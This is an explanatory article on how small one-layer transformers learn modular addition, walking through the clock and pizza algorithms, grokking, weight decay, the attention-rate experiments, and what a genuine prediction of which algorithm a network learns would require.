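# Clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition as a test of predicting what a network learns

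## The task, the networks and what would count as a prediction

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number. A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12. For any whole number p in place of 12, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of the two inputs by p. With p = 59, the value used in most of the experiments discussed here, 40 and 30 give 11, because 70 leaves a remainder of 11 after division by 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs, so the whole task fits in one table.

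Neural networks small enough for people to analyze can learn this table perfectly. In 2023, two groups of researchers analyzed such networks and described two different algorithms, now known as the clock and the pizza. Modular addition is therefore a convenient test of whether anyone could have predicted how a network would compute its answers. Two general accounts of training, one based on volume and the other on simplicity, should yield a prediction. No published study appears to have tested either account this way, so anyone who wants the prediction has to derive it.

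### The network, part by part

The networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models, with only one layer. The version described here is the one Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

The network first converts the inputs a and b into vectors. Each number from 0 to 58 has its own embedding vector, a list of d adjustable values, where d is the width of the network (128 by default). The network doesn't receive the numbers as quantities, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 lies between 6 and 8. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares this kind of task to a Sudoku, because the network sees part of a table of unrelated symbols and has to fill in the blanks. The network then adds a second vector to each embedding to mark whether the number came first or second. The resulting vectors are x₁ for a and x₂ for b.

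Four attention heads then each take a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, pass it through learned matrices and add the result to x₂. In a standard transformer, which has trainable attention, the weights are calculated from x₁ and x₂, so each head multiplies one quantity that depends on the inputs by another. Zhong and colleagues also built networks with constant attention, in which every weight is 1 for all inputs. The output is then y = x₂ + A(x₁ + x₂), where the matrix A combines the four heads, and this step never multiplies a component of x₁ by a component of x₂.

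The vector y then passes through a hidden layer of 4d units, or 512 at the default width. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the entries of y, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In a constant-attention network, ReLU is the only nonlinear step, since the others only scale and add values. Another matrix maps the 512 outputs back to width d, and the network adds the result to y.

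A final matrix turns that vector into 59 scores, the logits, one for each possible answer. The highest logit is the network's answer.

Training starts from random values for all these matrices and vectors. At each step, the training program measures the loss, a penalty that is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability, and shifts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 steps and kept the other 20% to test the network on pairs it had not been trained on. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so weights that do little to lower the loss end up near zero. Based on the published dimensions, a network of the default width has roughly 210,000 adjustable values and only about 2,785 training examples to fit, so many different settings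 of those values can fit them.

Some of those settings only memorise the training pairs, so a network can get every one of them right and still do no better than chance on the rest. Sometimes, long after the network has fitted its training data, its accuracy on unseen examples climbs from chance to nearly perfect. Power and colleagues named this grokking. Their best-known example was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

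Weight decay strongly affects grokking. Power and colleagues found that it improved generalisation more than the other adjustments they tried. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, got no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found grokking on addition modulo 97 only within a narrow range of weight decay, with both too little and too much preventing it. But the million-step example from 2022 used no weight decay, so weight decay is probably a strong help rather than a strict requirement. The delay also depends on the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training pairs, the gap between training and test performance disappears.

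### Two algorithms behind one score

Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what a network has learned once it has grokked. They mainly studied a one-layer transformer with trainable attention that added modulo 113. It was trained on 30% of the pairs and generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. They then analysed its weights with the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. There is no particular reason to expect a memorised table to consist of only a few frequencies. This network's embeddings contained only six sizeable frequencies out of 56, and the later parts of the network made substantial use of five.

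At each of these frequencies, the network places every number at an angle on a circle, represents that angle by its sine and cosine, and combines the sines and cosines of a and b into those of a + b. The best evidence is that when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply, and when they removed everything except the five, it fell by 70%. If the waves were a by-product of some other computation, removing that computation should have raised the loss.

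Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the clock. Their networks with trainable attention appeared to follow it. Similar networks with constant attention also arranged the numbers in circles, but their score for the right answer depended on how far apart a and b were, which is inconsistent with the clock. Zhong and colleagues proposed a second algorithm, the pizza, which adds the two vectors instead of their angles and reads off the direction of the sum. Both kinds of network answered every withheld question correctly.

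Accuracy could miss the difference because, for each pair, it registers only whether the right answer got the highest of 59 scores. A network produces 205,379 scores over the whole table, and two networks can differ on nearly all of them and still give the same answers. Accuracy also doesn't directly measure the steps that produced the scores. Loss can miss a change in those steps too. In Nanda and colleagues' training run, the loss on training and test pairs stayed flat between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the data, while the wave-based computation was taking over from memorisation inside the network.

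Networks that perform equally well can also differ internally on other tasks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer in each network. They tested a group by copying its activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed to match the first input. Two units were enough in ten networks, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

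A difference like that does not necessarily amount to a different algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) distinguish the algorithm, which is the procedure that computes the answer, from the circuit, which is the way neurons carry out that procedure. In networks that add modulo 31, they changed only how the training signal was shared among neurons, and the effective number of neurons in a layer of 256 rose from about 154 to about 254. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Their checks indicated that the algorithm stayed the same throughout, a computation with waves rather than the pizza algorithm. A forecast of "the mechanism" therefore has to specify whether it is about the algorithm or the circuit. Zhong and colleagues presented the clock–pizza split as a claim about algorithms.

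A single network may support several descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a tiny network that computed the logical function XOR perfectly, and found many sub-networks that each computed XOR on their own. Each of these sub-networks also had several valid interpretations. The problem may well be milder for modular addition, which has thousands of possible inputs compared with XOR's four. But the finding that a network is a clock still depends on the standard of evidence behind it.

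### Volume and simplicity

Reverse-engineering has so far mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), there is still plenty of room for work on how and why those mechanisms form. One of the questions Levine (2026) lists for mathematicians in *Math for AI safety* is which algorithm training selects when many fit the training data. Volume and simplicity are two possible criteria.

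According to the volume account, training tends to end in whichever kind of solution takes up the most room in the space of possible weight settings. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe it as the idea that, apart from the loss, relative volume is the main factor determining which networks gradient descent produces.

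According to the simplicity account, training tends to find the solution that is simplest by some measure, such as the size of its weights or the length of its shortest description. In an influential version, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that simple functions are the ones a network is most likely to express when its weights are picked at random.

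The two accounts overlap, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, argue that volume is best seen as a consequence of simplicity. More important for clocks and pizzas, both accounts were developed to explain why networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used a bias towards simple functions to predict with good accuracy which functions trained networks end up computing. A function in their sense is a table of inputs and answers, so a clock and a pizza count as the same function. Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis by comparing solutions that generalise well with solutions that generalise badly, and clocks and pizzas both generalise well. Scherlis and Belrose's wording is broad enough to cover two mechanisms for one function. The narrower versions predict nothing here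 until someone extends them, and any test would then be a test of the extension as well as the original account.

### What a prediction needs

A claim about which algorithm a network will learn counts as a prediction only if the outcome is defined beforehand, because it is easy to explain afterwards why the pizza was the roomier or simpler solution. The definition must be a rule that classifies a trained network as "clock", "pizza" or "neither" (some networks are neither), with cut-offs set before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise a borderline network can be assigned to whichever side suits the theory. The rule also has to track a real difference. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the constant-attention and trainable-attention networks implement the same algorithm. If they are right, the outcome needs a new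 definition.

A forecast must be based on a quantity that can be measured without knowing the outcome. Nanda and colleagues devised measures that change smoothly before the sudden jump in test accuracy, but computing them requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses. The measures help explain a finished run, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come. For clocks and pizzas, it would be fair to train one example of each, measure the volume of parameter space around both, and forecast how often fresh runs will produce each kind. Counting the fresh runs first and then choosing a measure that agrees would not be fair. This is more tempting with simplicity, because there are so many ways to measure it.

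Some researchers state their predictions before running experiments. Scherlis and Belrose listed several, including that, among networks with low training loss, those that generalise better should sit in larger neighbourhoods of similar networks. Before auditing seven language models, He and colleagues registered 223 claims about the models' internal mechanisms, with a range for the number of interventions needed to establish each one. They established 220, and 89% took a number of interventions within the registered range.

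Last, both the clock and the pizza must be possible outcomes. A forecast that a constant-attention network will learn a pizza will very likely come true, but it needs no theory of volume or simplicity. The clock relies on a multiplication that constant attention does not supply, so the forecast's success would be evidence about the architecture. A proper test would hold the architecture and training settings fixed, change only the random starting values, and find clocks in some runs and pizzas in others. There is some reason to think such settings exist. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with fully trainable attention, where one might expect only clocks, and after several tries got one that met their definition of a pizza. They do not report how many tries it took or what the other networks turned out to be, and a forecast for that setting would have to match those results.

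## The clock and pizza algorithms step by step

Both algorithms begin by arranging the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle. A whole number k, the frequency, sets the spacing: number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The embedding of a then contains the two coordinates of that point:

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa)

With p = 59 and k = 1, 40 sits at about 244° and 30 at about 183°. These angles add up to about 427°, which is the same direction as 67°, the position of 11. The sum wraps around correctly because 59 steps make one full turn. Other frequencies work equally well. With k = 17, each number sits 17 places further round than the one before it, so the numbers occupy the same 59 positions in a different order.

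However, the network has coordinates rather than angles, and adding coordinates doesn't add angles. The clock and pizza algorithms get around this in different ways.

### The clock

The clock uses the angle-sum identities from trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Every term on the right is a coordinate of a multiplied by a coordinate of b. Once the network has these four products, the rest is addition with fixed weights. For each candidate answer c, the final layers hold the fixed numbers cos wc and sin wc and compute the logit

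cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. It does not depend on a − b, so the right answer gets the same score for every pair of inputs. In the network that added modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of five such cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

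If the arithmetic were exact, one frequency would be enough to identify the right answer, but the margin would be small. With p = 59, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.994, whatever the frequency. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores almost cancel. For the three frequencies that Zhong and colleagues found in their constant-attention network (17, 3 and 44), adding the cosines with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score below 2.

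### How attention multiplies

The clock needs products, and a standard attention head can supply them. The head turns x₁ and x₂ into two value vectors, v₁ and v₂, and gives each a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two scores, the weights depend only on the difference s between them. The weight on v₁ is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which equals ½ + ½·tanh(s/2), and v₂ gets the remainder. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is almost straight near zero. Collecting the terms gives the output of the head:

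½(v₁ + v₂) + ½·tanh(s/2)·(v₁ − v₂)

The first half of this expression is a plain average. The second half is a multiplication, because s and v₁ − v₂ both depend on the inputs. Suppose that tanh(s/2) is proportional to cos wa − cos wb, and that one entry of v₁ − v₂ is sin wa − sin wb. Their product is

½·sin 2wa + ½·sin 2wb − sin w(a+b)

The last term is the sine that the clock algorithm needs, with a minus sign that later weights can reverse. Each of the other two terms depends on only one input, and the rest of the network has to cancel them.

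Nanda and colleagues found attention weights of this kind. Their networks took an equals sign as a third input, but it received less than half a percent of the attention, so the two-vector formula still applies. In each of the four heads, the weight on a was close to ½ plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. This description accounted for about 98% to 99% of the variation. The S-shape of the curve hardly mattered, since replacing it with a straight line slightly lowered the loss, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

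But only two of the four heads multiplied waves of the same frequency, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads had weights that mirrored each other and nearly identical value vectors, so together they passed on v₁ + v₂, much as constant attention would. The network used five frequencies, so the hidden layer must have computed the products for the remaining three.

A hidden layer can produce products by adding its inputs and then applying a nonlinear function. The simplest case is a unit that squares its input, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v² contains the product uv. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used this to write down a full set of weights for modular addition in a network without attention. Each hidden unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the sum, which yields a wave in a + b along with several unwanted waves. The phases of the waves, meaning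 where they start in their cycle, differ from unit to unit. Gromov chose the output weights so that the waves in a + b line up across units while the unwanted ones are out of phase and cancel.

With constant attention, the multiplying term disappears, and the hidden layer has to produce any products from the sum of the two embeddings. Zhong and colleagues' attention rate, which sets how far attention is between constant and trainable, scales the multiplying term. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report the same sum of vectors in trained "clock" networks, so the difference between constant and trainable attention may be smaller in practice than in theory.

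### The pizza

The pizza starts from that sum. Two arrows of equal length add up to an arrow that points midway between them, and the further apart they point, the shorter the result. For the average of two points on the circle, the identity is

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The direction of this vector depends only on a + b, as the task requires. Its angle is w(a+b)/2, half the angle of the right answer, and the factor in front can be negative, which reverses the vector. On a clock face, 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both make 5, and both pairs have midpoints in the direction the hour hand points at half past two. The pair 6 + 11 also makes 5, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at half past eight. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which gives the pizza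 algorithm its name.

The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike and double the angle. Absolute values achieve both. Write t for w(a+b)/2 and r for |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The absolute values of the two coordinates are r·|cos t| and r·|sin t|, and their difference is close to the wave at twice the angle:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree exactly when t is a multiple of π/4. In between they differ by at most about 0.17. At t = π/8, close to the worst point, the left side is 0.541 and the right side is 0.707. The same trick with axes turned by 45° gives an approximation to sin 2t. Since 2t = w(a+b), the network now has r·cos w(a+b) and r·sin w(a+b), and the final step is the same as in the clock. The logit for answer c is approximately

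|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The pizza's logit is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues prove that any function that treats a and b alike and combines their four coordinates linearly has cos(w(a−b)/2) as a factor. The input to every hidden unit that receives only the sum of the embeddings therefore contains this factor, whatever the unit's weights. This is why they identify a pizza by how its logits depend on a − b, rather than by any exact arrangement of weights.

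ReLU units can compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each absolute value takes two units, so this minimal version needs eight units for each frequency. The direction it produces is off by up to 3.2°, while neighbouring answers are 6.1° apart when p = 59. If the error is more than half that spacing, the network picks a neighbouring answer. With only one frequency, this would happen for nearly a fifth of the answers.

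Zhong and colleagues describe the eight-unit version as an example, but the trained pizza network whose weights they inspected used far more units. It had no attention and two hidden layers, and the second layer turned out to act as a purely linear step. For one of the network's circles, 44 units in the first hidden layer had sizeable weights. With the published weights, the combined output of these units closely follows a wave at twice the angle. Most units served a single circle, so the circles hardly interfered with one another.

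### The hidden layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues ran the network on all the inputs and inspected the outputs to establish that the hidden layer doubles the angle. That confirms the result but doesn't explain why dozens of units with irregular-looking weights add up to a clean wave. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found an explanation in the weights. They trained constant-attention networks with p = 59 and 512 hidden units, and examined one network in detail. It used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and nearly every hidden unit worked mainly at one of them.

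Each unit has a phase φ, which sets the direction of the summed vector that it responds to most strongly. Apart from the factor r and a constant, its output is ReLU(cos(t + φ)). The weight connecting the unit to answer c is cos(wc + ψ), where ψ is a second phase. Yip and colleagues found that ψ was almost exactly 2φ and that the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. At frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases was 0.054 radians, which corresponds to about 116 units.

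Adding up the contributions of these units is then a way of approximating an area. Imagine a curve whose height at φ is ReLU(cos(t + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ). Each unit contributes one rectangle, with a height given by the curve at that unit's phase and a width given by the size of its weights. With infinitely many units the rectangles would fill the area exactly, and the total would be

∫ ReLU(cos(t + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos w(a+b−c)

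where φ runs over a full turn. The doubled phase is what makes this work. ReLU cuts off the negative half of a cosine, and the remaining shape is a mixture of waves: a constant, the original wave, a wave at twice its frequency and weaker ones at higher even multiples. The output weight goes through two cycles while φ goes through one. Over a full turn, everything cancels except the part of the mixture that also goes through two cycles, and that part is the doubled angle. If cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the unit's input changes sign, which is equivalent to moving φ by half a turn. Doubling turns half a turn into a full turn, so the answer is unaffected.

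The eight-unit version of the pizza algorithm uses the same sum with eight rectangles, at phases 45° apart. Because there are so few rectangles, |cos t| − |sin t| only approximates cos 2t.

Yip and colleagues tested their interpretation by comparing the sum over actual units with the exact integral. The error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size for the four frequencies. They also proved upper limits on the error directly from the weights, without running the network on every input. These limits were much looser, between 48% and 70%, because the method of proof mostly ignores how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. A limit below 100% still shows that the match with the integral is not meaningless.

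The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, every hidden unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Of these, 78 closely matched the doubled phase at all their main frequencies, and 54 had phases that were roughly evenly spread by the paper's criterion. The measured errors stayed below 10% for 82% of the network-frequency combinations in the 100 networks.

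If the hidden layer approximates an integral, a wider network should approximate it more accurately, because it has more units and therefore more, narrower rectangles. With evenly spaced phases and equal widths, the largest stray wave is about 9% of the wanted one with eight units and 1.5% with 16, and it would be negligible with 116. If the 116 phases were independent and random and the rectangles had equal widths, the error would typically be tens of percent. The measured error of 3% to 5% lies in between, so training evidently arranges the units better than chance but not perfectly. Gromov likewise found that his formula with random phases became more accurate as the network got wider, and that trained networks needed less width than the formula because their phases cancelled the unwanted waves more effectively. He also found that networks with ReLU units needed more width to reach 100%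 accuracy than networks with squaring units.

Extra width doesn't help attention in the same way. In Zhong and colleagues' networks, the hidden layer grows from 128 units at width 32 to 2,048 at width 512, but the number of attention heads stays at four, and each head supplies a single multiplier for a given pair of inputs. On this reading, wider networks should be more likely to learn the pizza algorithm.

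Later work on networks without attention supports the general picture. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 ReLU units to add modulo 23. They again found output phases that were twice the input phases and spread almost evenly within each frequency. They describe the result as a majority vote, in which each unit gives a noisy signal and the noise cancels across the group. With so many units for such a small p, their network used all 11 available frequencies, whereas most of Yip and colleagues' networks used three to five.

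Two other papers prove results about idealised networks of unlimited width. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that ReLU units with random phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for three constructions, including one that replaces the smooth waves with square waves, which jump between two values. With enough units, the exact shape of the wave is therefore not essential.

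In these two proofs, as in Gromov's formula, each hidden unit has one phase for a and an independent phase for b. Averaging over many such units removes the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| and leaves a logit that depends only on a + b − c. In the pizza algorithm, the embeddings of a and b are added before they reach the hidden units, so each unit has a single phase for both inputs and the factor remains. A hidden layer that receives a and b separately can therefore produce the clock's pattern of logits without attention multiplying anything.

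### Near-opposite pairs

The pizza algorithm is weak when the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is small. The factor is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, which has no direction. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums but all have this midpoint. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With k = 1 and a − b = 29, the two numbers are 177° apart and the factor is only 0.03.

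In a perfect pizza algorithm, a small factor shrinks the scores of all 59 answers by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change and it causes no errors. In a real network, the logits also include contributions that don't shrink with it, such as those from the constants in the hidden units or from the parts of the network that bypass the hidden layer. These can outweigh a signal at 3% of its full strength. Even if the right answer still scores highest, the network gives it little more probability than the others, which raises the loss.

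Using several frequencies reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For a − b = 29, the factors at frequencies 17, 3 and 44 are about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. The circle with frequency 3 is almost useless for these pairs, but the other two still provide a clear signal. With equal weights, the right answer gets a total of 0.91, compared with 3 when a = b. That is about 30% of full strength, while the single circle with k = 1 gives only 3%. These pairs are still a weak spot, since only a − b = 26 has a slightly lower total with these frequencies.

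Zhong and colleagues measured how much each circle contributes by removing the rest from the embeddings. With only the strongest circle, the pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With the three strongest circles, it got 91.4% right. The clock network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not vary with a − b. This difference is expected from the two formulas. Both networks use extra circles to separate the right answer from the wrong ones, but the pizza network also needs them to handle pairs that are nearly opposite on one of its circles.

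The pizza network also had three circles that Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each main circle of frequency k had a companion of frequency 2k. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so two numbers that are 180° apart on the main circle are 360° apart on the companion, which puts them in the same place. The companion is therefore strongest for the pairs on which the main circle fails.

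It also works more simply. On the companion circle, the midpoint of the two inputs is

cos w(a−b) · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b))

The direction is already w(a+b), with no half-angle to double, so this contribution needs no absolute values or any other nonlinear step. The output weights give it a minus sign, which makes its contribution to the logit for answer c

−cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c)

For a near-opposite pair, cos w(a−b) is close to −1, so the companion raises the score of the right answer. When a = b, the companion lowers that score, but the main circle is at full strength and makes up for the loss. At a − b = 29, the companions of frequencies 17, 3 and 44 contribute factors of 0.62, 0.99 and 0.70, before weighting. The largest factor belongs to frequency 3, which has the weakest main circle of the three at this difference.

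The pizza network answered 100% of pairs correctly with all six circles, 99.7% with only the three main circles, and 16.7% with only the three companions. The paper does not explain why this 99.7% differs from the 91.4% for the three strongest circles. Companions appear to matter more early in training. In another constant-attention network, removing one companion circle after 600 passes through the training data reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that companions form early to make up for the weakness of the main circles, and that weight decay later removes most of their influence.

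Accuracy may understate the companions' effect, however. Yip and colleagues compared all the logits of their main network with both formulas. The clock formula fit better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula (1 would be a perfect fit), although they had expected the opposite. To find out why, they split ReLU(x) into ½|x| + ½x. The logits from the absolute-value part followed the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock. The difference came from the rest of the signal, because most hidden units had a weaker second frequency, almost always twice the main one, that contributed a term of the same form as a companion circle. This term strengthened the scores where the pizza factor is small, which brought the full logits much closer to the clock formula.

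So a network can follow the pizza algorithm and still produce scores that resemble the clock algorithm's. How close the resemblance is may depend on training. Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2, and Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01. If weight decay removes the companions' influence, the much weaker setting would leave more of it in place, though neither paper tests this.

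## Training the networks and mapping where each algorithm appears

Besides weight decay, a network's width and the extent to which its attention is trainable might also decide which algorithm it learns. Zhong and colleagues varied these two settings and recorded which algorithm each trained network appeared to use. Their map of the results has pizza networks on one side and clock networks on the other. Any prediction about the two algorithms has to match this map, so it matters how they made it and which networks they left out.

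### The 2023 recipe

Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 pairs for p = 59 and used the rest for validation. The network had a default width d of 128, four attention heads of d/4 dimensions each (rounded down), and a hidden layer of 4d ReLU units. The two positions could attend to each other, and the network produced its output at the last position. It had no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include.

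Training used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay factor of 2. Each step used the whole training set, so one pass through the data (an epoch) was a single step. Each run lasted 20,000 epochs.

The weight decay is strong. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 0.998, which is 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay factor. A weight that receives no gradient from the loss therefore halves about every 350 steps, or more than 50 times in a run, so any sizeable structure in a finished network is there because training kept rebuilding it.

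The small p and the large share of training pairs sped up training. The whole project still took 226 days of computing on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, though Zhong and colleagues expect a replication to need far less.

### The attention rate

Each attention head has a table of weights, M. With two inputs, the table has two rows and two columns, and each row contains the weights that one position gives to the two inputs. In normal attention, each row adds up to 1. Zhong and colleagues replaced M with

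M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table of the same size with a 1 in every entry, and α is the attention rate. Setting α to 0 gives constant attention, and setting it to 1 gives fully trainable attention.

The effect follows from the formula for a single head. In the row that produces the answer, M gives ½(v₁ + v₂) + ½·tanh(s/2)·(v₁ − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the value vectors and s is the difference between their scores. J simply gives v₁ + v₂. Combining the two in proportions α and 1 − α yields

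(1 − α/2)·(v₁ + v₂) + (α/2)·tanh(s/2)·(v₁ − v₂)

The first term is additive and the second is multiplicative. As α goes from 0 to 1, the weight on the additive term falls from 1 to ½ and the weight on the multiplicative term rises from 0 to ½. At α = ½, the weights are ¾ and ¼. The additive term therefore still has a weight of ½ when attention is fully trainable, at α = 1.

The dial α changes the total attention weight as well as the balance between adding and multiplying. Each row of M′ sums to 2 − α, so constant attention has twice the total weight of normal attention. The learned matrices can grow to compensate, but weight decay penalizes that growth.

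The papers contain a few inconsistencies. One version of the 2023 paper has the identity matrix in place of J. Each position would then attend only to itself, so the position that gives the answer would never receive the input *a*. The paper's appendix describes a matrix of ones, and so do McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), who reused the architecture in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. The 2023 paper also swaps the labels of its two example networks once. Model A, which has constant attention, uses the pizza algorithm, and Model B uses the clock. Yip and colleagues describe the dial backwards, with 0 for normal attention, and they fixed their constant attention weights at ½ instead of 1.

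### The boundary between pizzas and clocks

Zhong and colleagues ran three sets of experiments:

- one-layer networks of width 128, each with a random α between 0 and 1
- one-layer networks with a random α and a random width between 32 and 512, drawn so that each doubling of width was equally likely
- networks of width 128 with two, three or four layers and a random α.

They then scored the trained networks on gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, the two measures they used to tell pizzas from clocks. Among the one-layer networks of width 128, pizzas dominated at low α and clocks at high α, with a clear transition between them. When the width varied too, the transition came at a higher α in wider networks, and the boundary looked almost straight on a plot of α against width.

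They located the boundary by running a logistic regression for each measure, which estimates the probability that a network falls on one side of a cut-off. The cut-offs were 98% for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance. A standard logistic regression with two inputs always draws a straight line, so the fitted lines show roughly where the boundary is, but any evidence that it is straight has to come from the scatter of individual networks. The trend seems to continue beyond the range they mapped, since extrapolating it led them to try width 1,024, where they found a pizza network with fully trainable attention.

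"The Clock and the Pizza" attributes the choice of algorithm to the relative influence of attention and the linear layers. A high α gives attention more influence, which favours the clock, while a low α gives the linear layers more influence, which favours the pizza. Extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, so a wider network needs a higher α to favour the clock.

This explanation fits the map, but Zhong and colleagues did not test it separately. One test would be to vary the number of heads, which was always four, while keeping the width fixed. If the explanation is right, more heads should move the boundary towards lower α.

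McCracken and colleagues found that hidden units in narrower networks more often respond to a second frequency alongside their main one. A similar effect could change the two measures even if the algorithm stayed the same. Yip and colleagues had already found that a second frequency can make a pizza network's scores look like a clock network's.

The map also shows networks only at the end of training. In a network with fully trainable attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern appear early in training and then gradually disappear.

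### Changes to the transformer

Zhong and colleagues made three changes to the set-up, one at a time, and repeated the one-layer experiments with each. The pizza and clock algorithms, and the transition between them, appeared every time.

The first change replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function that lets some small negative values through. The pizza algorithm still appeared, so it doesn't depend on the sharp corner in ReLU, even though its simplest formula uses absolute values.

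In the second, the two inputs had separate embeddings. The network received b as b + 59, so it had 118 symbols to learn and no indication that a 7 in first place and a 7 in second place were the same number. Training often lined up the two sets of embeddings anyway, so each number had nearly the same position on both circles. The match wasn't always exact. In one pizza network, the 6 of the first input lined up with the 3 of the second on one of the circles, so the score for the right answer peaked near a − b = 3 instead of a = b.

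The third change added an equals sign after the two numbers, as in the networks where Nanda and colleagues first described the clock. This makes it less likely that the map is a side effect of reading the answer at the same position as b.

### Networks without attention

Zhong and colleagues also trained four kinds of network without attention, using the same data and training settings. All internal vectors and hidden layers had 256 entries. The networks differed in how they combined the embeddings x₁ and x₂ and in the number of hidden layers.

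| How the network combines its inputs | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds x₁ and x₂ | 1 | Less pizza-like than the two networks below |
| Adds x₁ and x₂ | 2 | Lower distance irrelevance, more often circular |
| Applies the first linear layer to x₁ and x₂ separately, then adds | 2 | Very similar to the previous network |
| Concatenates x₁ and x₂ into one longer vector | 1 | Very high distance irrelevance, often not circular |

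The similarity between the second and third networks is expected, because they can compute exactly the same functions. Applying a linear layer to two vectors and adding the results is the same as applying it to their sum, except that the layer's constants are added twice.

The concatenating network's distance irrelevance is closer to a clock's than a pizza's, but the network has no attention with which to multiply. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles in one of the circular examples, the pattern of scores resembled a clock's but was not the same, and they left it for later work. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same contrast in 2025 when they compared 703 networks that added their inputs with 703 that concatenated them. The two kinds lay at nearly opposite extremes on both measures.

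This is probably because a concatenating network has separate weights for a and b, so its hidden units can have the independent phases that remove the pizza algorithm's dependence on a − b.

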